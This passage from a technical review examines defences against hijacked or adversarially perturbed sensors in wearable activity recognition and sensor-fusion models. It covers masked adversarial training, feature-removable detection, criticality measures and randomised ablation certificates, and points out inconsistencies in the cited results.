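The budgets were also small, at 8/256 for video and motion. A hijacked sensor has no such cap. Larger changes to its data could be easier to detect, but they also have more influence if the detector is not quite certain. Suppose the detector gives a weight of 0.94 to the network that leaves out the ankle, and this network scores the correct activity 2 points above a wrong one. The other networks share the remaining weight of 0.06. If false ankle readings make them score the wrong activity 40 points above the correct one, the correct activity's combined lead is 0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 40 = −0.52, so the answer is wrong. A developer could prevent this by ignoring the suspected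 device completely or by limiting the networks' outputs.

Detection is also easier when the sources carry much the same information. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, Yang and colleagues combined a camera image with two depth maps, each of which can locate cars well on its own. The detector identified the attacked source in 94% to 98% of cases, compared with 73% to 89% on EPIC-Kitchens, where it also gave false alarms for about a third of the clean clips. MHealth is probably closer to EPIC-Kitchens, because its single-device models have different weaknesses.

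#### An attacker who cannot see the other sources

In one test, Yang and colleagues computed the changes using a single-source model, without the other sources' data or any knowledge of how the full model combines them. Someone who had hijacked only the ankle device would have similarly little information. The changes still reduced the ordinary joined-features model's accuracy on verbs to between 0.5% and 1.5%. The three designs trained with masks kept an accuracy of between 51% and 58%, about the same as the two-source models.

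This is encouraging for a defence against partial-feature attacks, but the attack was not adapted to the defended models. A harder test would be to train a generator with access to only one source against those models. The PGD results in the table above give a first estimate of the damage such a generator could do under the same cap.

#### Comparison with training the whole model

Yang and colleagues argue that adversarial training of the whole model takes too much computation and lowers accuracy on clean inputs too much. They compare it directly with their own approach only on MOSI, a set of film reviews for which the model uses text, sound and video to judge whether the speaker is positive or negative.

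| Training | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 61.2% | 74.4% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Detector and fusion networks only | 82.0% | 73.2% | 69.9% | 66.1% |

The first row is suspicious because the model appears to be more accurate under attack than without one. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under a worst-case attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. The attack may have been weak, or the evaluation may contain an error. The comparison therefore does not establish that adversarial training of the whole model lowers clean accuracy by 20 points.

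The savings in computation also depend on the task. The retrained part contains about 3% of the parameters on KITTI but nearly two thirds on EPIC-Kitchens.

#### When the model combines its sources

Yang and colleagues also compared early fusion, which mixes the inputs before extracting features, with late fusion, which processes each input separately before combining them. They tested both types of model without a defence, giving each five frames from the same video clip and attacking one. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 22.5% with early fusion and from 73.5% to 67.0% with late fusion.

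The MHealth model of Kurniawan and colleagues takes all 23 channels into a single network, so it is an early-fusion design. Processing each device separately might make it more robust even before adversarial training. The improvement could be small, however, because averaging separate predictions gave no useful protection on EPIC-Kitchens, where the sources differ more than the nearly interchangeable frames of a single clip.

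#### Recent work on combined sensors

Most recent research on attacks against combined sensors concerns self-driving cars. *SoK* (2026), a review of that field, lists several studies that found weaknesses in sensor fusion, including one that concludes fusion alone is not enough against a coordinated attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic test of how well camera-radar systems withstand attacks. It covers five of them and lists attack-aware training as one possible improvement.

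*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) attacked one input source at a time with PGD and found that some were much more vulnerable than others. The paper criticises most existing methods for attacking every source in the same way during training. For a wearable model, this suggests first measuring how much damage an attack on each device does, then training more against attacks on the most vulnerable ones.

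A single cause can also affect several sensors at once. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), researchers have made 3D-printed objects that deceive both a car's camera and its laser scanner. A wearable system has the same problem if one software flaw affects several devices. A defence designed for only one false source may then accept false readings because most of the sources give them.

### Training on masked attacks

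A developer who expects attackers to hijack devices can include such attacks in adversarial training. For each window, the developer runs PGD three times, once on each MHealth device, with the full sensor range as the budget, and trains on the worst result. Covering takeovers of two devices adds three more runs, one for each pair. With the eight sensor groups in the 2025 preprint on MHealth, each window would need 8 runs for single takeovers and 28 more for pairs.

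Tramèr and Boneh note that training time grows in proportion to the number of attack types. With three masks and seven-step PGD, training would take roughly 21 times as long as ordinary training, which is practical for a small activity model. If there are many masks, the developer could adapt Wu and colleagues' two-step method by replacing each device's data in turn with a fixed signal to see which replacement raises the loss most, then running PGD only on that device. This could miss the most vulnerable device for some windows, but it needs only one full attack per window.

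#### The cost in clean accuracy

In most of the experiments, training on attacks in several places reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Rectangle training left the face model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered the traffic sign model's by between 3 and 6 points in the versions selected for comparison. On EPIC-Kitchens, training with three masks did not reduce clean accuracy. On KITTI, the score for detecting cars fell from 93.5 to 90.6 with the detector design, a difference Yang and colleagues consider within the normal variation, but it fell to 71.4 with the design that joins the features and adds a linear layer. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on how the model combines its sources as well as on the number of masks.

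These drawbacks might be greater for an activity model that has to withstand arbitrary readings from any one device. The attacks in the EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI experiments could make only small changes, so the models could still get some reliable information from the attacked source. An MHealth model would have to rely on only the two devices that weren't attacked.

#### Masks left out of training

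Robustness can extend to masks not used in training. The face model of Wu and colleagues, trained on rectangles covering 10% of the image, was still 97.2% accurate with a patch covering 15% and 81.2% accurate at 20%, but only 24.2% accurate at 25%. Training on rectangles also protected against triangles, circles and a heart shape that covered 8% of a face.

However, the training rectangles could appear anywhere, so the model had already been trained on attacks on most of the areas that the new shapes covered. It would be much harder to train on attacks through the wrist and chest sensors and then test on attacks through the ankle sensor. None of the experiments on combined sources left one out in this way. In such a test, the detector design's output for a false ankle signal would have had no positive examples in training, so there is little reason to expect it to work.

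Training on a larger mask is a safer way to defend against attacks on a smaller one, because an attacker who can change only the ankle sensor's data is weaker than one who can change both the ankle and wrist data under the same cap. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) similarly trains models for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs, on changes to 60 pixels and tests them on changes to 10.

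This approach already reaches a limit with three wearable devices. An attacker who can change the data from any two of them by any amount can outvote the third. Even if each device alone can identify the activity perfectly, the model cannot determine which data is genuine, just as when two devices disagree, so it cannot guarantee more than 50% accuracy on two equally common activities.

If each device can identify the activity alone, a classifier needs at least five devices to withstand an attacker who controls any two of them, and training would have to cover all ten pairs. Five may not be enough if the devices are as imperfect as those in MHealth.

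## Defences that do not need the attack in advance

Some defences train on no attacked data. The one designed for hijacked sensors, the feature-removable model, classifies a window with and without each device's readings and compares the results. The developer still has to list the devices an attacker might take over, as in masked adversarial training, but need not assume anything about how the attacker computes the false readings or how large they are.

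### A model that can leave out sensors

An ordinary network trained on all 23 MHealth channels gives unreliable answers when nine of them are missing. Tsunoda's 2021 master's thesis at Osaka University, *On an adversarial example attack by partially monitoring and tampering input features*, modified the network to work without some of its inputs. Kurniawan and colleagues, also at Osaka, adapted the design to activity recognition in their 2023 preprint.

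The network sets the excluded inputs to zero and scales up the rest. Node *i* of the first layer computes

$$o_i = a\left(\frac{N_{\text{all}}}{N_{\text{selected}}}\sum_k w_{k,i}\,x_k + b_i\right)$$

where *a* is the activation function, *w* the weights and *b* the bias. Without the ankle device, 14 of the 23 channels remain, so the network multiplies their sum by 23/14, or about 1.64. This keeps the later layers working with values of roughly the usual size.

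The last layer also changes from a softmax to a sigmoid, which gives each activity its own value between 0 and 1, so the values need not add up to 1. If the data from the remaining sensors are not enough to distinguish walking from climbing stairs, both can receive a high value.

Training encourages this through a weighted loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w(t_i)\left[t_i\log y_i + (1-t_i)\log(1-y_i)\right]$$

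Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the output for activity *i*, and *t*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for the correct activity and 0 for the others. Kurniawan and colleagues set *w*(1) to 20 and *w*(0) to 1, so missing the correct activity costs far more than including a wrong one. If an activity has a true probability *p* given the remaining sensors, the output that minimises the expected loss is

$$y = \frac{20p}{1+19p}$$

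A probability of 50% gives an output of 0.95, and a probability of 7% is enough to reach 0.60, the level at which Kurniawan and colleagues count an activity as recognised. The outputs are therefore best read as a list of activities that the sensor data do not rule out.

The program excludes inputs at random during training, which takes little more computation than ordinary training. With all sensors in use and no attack, the model's average precision was 0.98 and its average recall 0.99, while the original network scored 0.98 on both. Precision is the share of windows labelled as an activity that show that activity, and recall is the share of an activity's windows that receive its label. Unlike adversarial training in the Adar experiments, this method did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean data.

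### The first test, on images

Tsunoda found no suitable public data from multiple sensors and used MNIST digits instead, cutting each image into nine blocks that stood for nine sensors. The attacker's generator received one block and could replace it with anything. Replacing the middle block got 98.9% of ones classified as sevens, while replacing any one corner block did so for less than 1%.

The defence uses SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, to find blocks that strongly influence the label. The feature-removable model then classifies the image without each of these blocks in turn. If the original label becomes unlikely when one block is missing, the defence reports an attack. If the original label stays plausible but other labels are also plausible, it reports the image as suspicious.

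| Images | Attack | Suspicious | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 attacked | 212 | 26 | 2 |
| 100 clean | 1 | 40 | 59 |

These counts give a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 1%. An operator who also checked the suspicious images would find 99% of the attacks but have to inspect 41% of the clean images. Tsunoda explains that some digits cannot be identified without a particular block, so the model lists several candidates even when nobody has tampered with the image.

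The attacked images came from the 24 most successful of 810 combinations of block, true digit and target digit, and 18 of the 24 used the middle block. The test therefore covers strong attacks through very few "sensors". The labels offered after the check included the correct digit in 230 of the 240 cases, and in 132 it was the only label offered.

SmoothGrad is a weak point because an attacker who knows about it could try to make the tampered block look unimportant. Kurniawan and colleagues drop this step and check every risk group.

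### Finding the hijacked device on MHealth

Their detection algorithm has three steps:

1. Classify the window using all sensors, and note every activity whose output exceeds a threshold α.
2. Classify it again without each risk group in turn.
3. Flag a group if leaving it out changes the output for a noted activity by more than β.

Suppose someone is standing and a hijacked ankle device makes the model output 0.95 for cycling. Without the ankle data, that output falls to 0.02, so the algorithm flags the ankle. Without the wrist data, it might fall only to 0.90, and the algorithm would not flag the wrist because the change of 0.05 is below a β of 0.1. If it fell to 0.80 instead, the algorithm would also flag the wrist, although its data is genuine.

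For the test, Kurniawan and colleagues trained one-device generators against the feature-removable model and tried to turn each activity into each of the other eleven. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output for the target activity exceeded 0.60 with all sensors in use. Success rates averaged 83% for the ankle, 53% for the wrist and 43% for the chest. These attacks are better evidence than the 2022 experiments that a generator works on new people, because the researchers trained it on eight people and attacked the other two.

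The algorithm missed fewer than 3% of the successful attacks at settings where it raised a false alarm on no more than 6% of clean windows. If the system classified a new ten-second window every ten seconds, 6% would mean about 22 false alarms an hour. If 1% of windows were attacked, only about one alarm in seven would be real.

Kurniawan and colleagues report an average recall of 0.92 and an average precision of 0.72 for identifying the hijacked sensors. The recall figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, where all but eight entries are exactly 1.00 and the lowest is 0.79. Precision varies much more, and was 0.22 when an attack through the chest device turned lying down into knee bends. The chest device supplies 5 of the 23 channels, and 5/23 is 0.22, so the algorithm probably flagged all three devices every time. An operator would then know that something was wrong but not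 which device to replace.

Precision matters even more if the system must keep working during an attack. When it left out the hijacked device, the feature-removable model had a recall of about 0.99 for every activity, whichever device was hijacked. Precision averaged between 0.97 and 0.99, with the lowest values for climbing stairs without the ankle device (0.71), knee bends without the chest device (0.75) and sitting without the wrist device (0.76). These results suggest that the remaining sensors can still recognise most MHealth activities accurately, but they assume that the system excludes the right device. If it also excluded a genuine device, it would depend on a single device and might recognise some activities poorly.

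The detection figures cover only successful attacks. An attack that fails to produce its target can still remove the correct activity from the output, and the evaluation does not count such cases. The preprint compares the method with other detectors only by their properties and includes no adversarially trained model. Kurniawan and colleagues published the study in *Results in Engineering* in December 2024.

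### What the attacker cannot avoid

Carlini and Wagner evaded ten earlier detection methods by adapting their attacks to those methods. Kurniawan and colleagues argue that their method differs because it relies on a property the attacker cannot change. When the model leaves out the hijacked device, nothing that device sends can affect its output.

The algorithm guarantees a limit on what an unflagged attack can do. Suppose a hijacked ankle device raises the output for a false activity above α, and the algorithm does not flag the ankle. The output for that activity without the ankle data must then be within β of the output with it, and therefore at least α − β. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, two of the settings that Kurniawan and colleagues tried, the attack can go unflagged only if the model already gives the false activity at least 0.6 from the chest and wrist data alone. This holds for a gradient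 attack, a generator or a replayed recording, and for changes of any size.

The weighted loss makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. In a perfectly fitted model, an output of 0.6 corresponds to a true probability of 7%, so an attacker can choose activities that are quite unlikely given the other sensors' readings. A smaller weight would leave the attacker fewer activities to choose from, but the model would omit the correct activity more often.

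The algorithm can also miss false activities that the guarantee does not cover. Kurniawan and colleagues count an activity as recognised when its output is above 0.60, but with α at 0.7 the algorithm examines only outputs above 0.7. A false activity with an output of 0.65 would therefore count as recognised without being checked. Setting α to 0.60 would make the algorithm examine these outputs too.

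An attacker who wants to hide an activity, for example to suppress a fall alarm, only has to lower the model's output for that activity, because the algorithm never examines activities with a low output. The developer could add a check for activities that become likely when a device is left out. That would probably cause many false alarms, since losing a device makes the model less certain even when all the data is genuine. Tsunoda's "suspicious" category responds to the same kind of uncertainty, and it included 40% of the clean images.

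The attacker can also cast suspicion on genuine devices. The answers computed without the wrist data or without the chest data still depend on the ankle data, which he controls, so he can try to make those answers change too. If he controls two devices, leaving out one at a time always leaves at least one false source in the input, so the developer would have to add every pair of devices to the list of risk groups.

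The reported detection rates do not show how often an attacker could exploit any of this, because the generators were trained to change the label, not to avoid detection. The multimodal detector of Yang and colleagues, which was tested against attacks on the whole defended model, did worse on the kitchen videos (73% to 89%), though the task and the size of the changes also differed. A similar test on MHealth could adapt the attack from *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. That attacker sees every sensor, and so could work out which activities the other devices do not rule out in each window and target one of them.

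### Measuring which devices the system needs

Detection fails where a device is essential, because the model then cannot contradict the false data. In a conference paper presented in February 2024, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, proposed finding these weaknesses before an attack. They define the criticality of a risk group *g* for activities *i* and *j* as

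$$C_g(i,j) = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{d\in D_i} Y^{g}_{j}(d)$$

*D*<sub>i</sub> is the set of windows that show activity *i*, and *Y*<sup>g</sup><sub>j</sub>(*d*) is the feature-removable model's output for activity *j* when it classifies window *d* without group *g*. A value near 1 means the model cannot rule out *j* when the person is doing *i*.

Most values for MHealth are close to zero. The table gives some of the exceptions, in both directions.

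| Device left out | Activities | First mistaken for second | Second mistaken for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | Walking, climbing stairs | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Ankle | Waist bends, knee bends | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Ankle | Jogging, running | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Wrist | Sitting, standing | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Wrist | Arm raises, standing | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Wrist | Sitting, arm raises | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Chest | Jumping, running | 0.43 | 0.00 |

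Some of these are easy to understand. Someone who raises their arms while standing moves little else, so without the wrist device the window looks like standing. The high value for walking and climbing stairs also fits the low precision for climbing stairs when the model leaves out the ankle device.

The differences between the two directions are harder to explain. If the chest and wrist data looked the same for walking and climbing stairs, the model should be unable to rule out either. The weighted loss can produce some asymmetry, but not this much. For two equally common activities and a perfectly fitted model, a value of 0.21 in one direction limits the other to 0.81. The value of 0.91 must therefore partly reflect errors in the trained model.

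The published table also appears to contain a copying error. The rows for standing, sitting and lying down are identical in the ankle and chest blocks, even for distinctive values such as 0.76 for standing mistaken for arm raises. The two devices record different things, so coincidence is a much less likely explanation. These three rows are probably wrong for at least one device, but the table does not show which. The duplication does not affect the values for walking and climbing stairs or any of the wrist values.

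The criticality values are also inconsistent with the detection study. Without the wrist sensor, the output for standing averages 0.97 on sitting windows, so at least 92% of those windows exceed the 0.60 threshold. With equal numbers of windows for each activity, the precision for standing could not exceed about 0.52, yet the 2023 preprint reports 1.00. The predicted blind spot does not appear either. With β at 0.1, the algorithm could detect a change in the output for standing in at most 30% of the sitting windows, yet its reported recall for wrist attacks that turned sitting into standing was 1.00. Differences between the trained models or the test windows may explain these discrepancies.

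A developer should therefore not treat one model's criticality as a fixed property of the sensors. A low value on new people is good evidence that the remaining devices can distinguish two activities. A high value may reflect the model rather than the sensors, and training several models would help determine which.

Kurniawan and colleagues use criticality in a design procedure. The developer decides which confusions matter, lists the sensors that one attacker could take over together, and calculates criticality for those cases. If a value is too high, the developer adds sensors and repeats the calculation. For example, an insurer might accept confusion between jogging and running but not between sitting and running. Confusion between sitting and running has a criticality of zero for every device.

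A new sensor helps only if it belongs to a different risk group, so a second ankle device with the same operating system might add data but not security. Kurniawan points out in his thesis that the risk of having a vulnerable device grows with the number of devices.

### Repairing the signal

*WearGuard* tries to protect models that use motion sensors by removing the perturbation before it can change the label. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, reconstructs a clean representation from the corrupted signal, with several other networks serving as teachers. A second part of the defence keeps the classifier's internal features consistent over time and preserves the relationships between activities.

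*WearGuard* reports recovering over 85% of clean accuracy under four major attacks, across several datasets and types of network. For a model that is 90% accurate on clean data, this means over 76.5% accuracy under attack.

How far this result extends to new attacks depends on the corrupted signals used to train the autoencoder. If they came from the same four attacks, the defence would have the same limitation as adversarial training. If they contained only ordinary noise, success against the four attacks would be evidence that the defence can handle attacks it has not seen.

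A test of this defence is adaptive only if the attacks account for both the autoencoder and the classifier. MagNet, an earlier defence for images, also reconstructed its inputs, and Tsunoda cites work by Carlini and Wagner that found adversarial examples against it.

A hijacked device is a harder case for this kind of defence. An autoencoder can remove changes that make a signal look unnatural, but it could detect a replayed recording only by comparing it with data from the other devices, as the feature-removable model does.

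### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the prediction for a particular window. Adversarial training normally does not provide one, because PGD can fail to find a harmful change that exists.

Randomised smoothing, which the Wi-Fi studies compared with adversarial training, can certify predictions against small changes. If a share *p* of many noisy copies of a window receive the same label, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the majority label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. A hijacked ankle device that changes each of its 4,500 values by 0.6 makes a change of length 40, far above this limit.

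Randomised ablation is better suited to defending against this attacker, because it assumes a limit on how many inputs he can change but not on how much he can change them. The system divides the window into *n* parts, keeps *k* of them at random and hides the rest. A classifier trained on incomplete windows then predicts a label. The system repeats this many times and takes the most frequent label.

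An attacker who controls *r* parts can influence only the votes that include at least one of them. Their share is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

In the worst case, the attacker moves all of these votes from the leading label to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the leader is ahead by more than 2Δ. The proof does not depend on how the attacker computes the false data, so it covers both generators and gradient attacks.

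Whether this defence is useful for wearables depends on how the window is divided into parts. If each of the 11,500 values in an MHealth window is a separate part, the ankle device controls 39% of them. With one value per vote, Δ is 0.39. With two, Δ is 0.63, so no lead can exceed 2Δ. Only votes based on a single value could be certified, and one value gives almost no information about the activity.

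Treating each device as one part works better. With three devices and one device per vote, Δ is one third, so the leading class must be ahead by more than two thirds, which requires all three single-device models to agree. With the 2022 models, the wrist model would again limit the result for walking to 53% of windows. Using two devices per vote would make the votes more accurate, but Δ would rise to two thirds and certification would be impossible.

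Dividing the channels into the eight sensor groups of the 2025 preprint makes a certificate easier to obtain against a smaller attack. If the attacker controls one group and each vote uses three, Δ is 3/8 and a lead of more than 75% is enough. There are only 56 ways to choose three groups from eight, so the system can evaluate them all instead of sampling at random. But an attacker who hijacks the whole ankle device controls three groups, and the certificate then works only if each vote uses one group.

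A system with a feature-removable model could classify each window three times, leaving out a different device each time, and report every activity that appears in any of the three answers. If an attacker controls one device, the answer that leaves it out is unaffected, whatever the device sends. At the recall of 0.99 that Kurniawan and colleagues measured, the combined list would include the correct activity in about 99% of windows. The attacker could still add false activities through the other two answers, so the list might be too long for an exercise log. The method could be worthwhile for fall detection if the model recognises falls equally well without each device, because the attacker could cause false alarms but could not remove a fall from the list.
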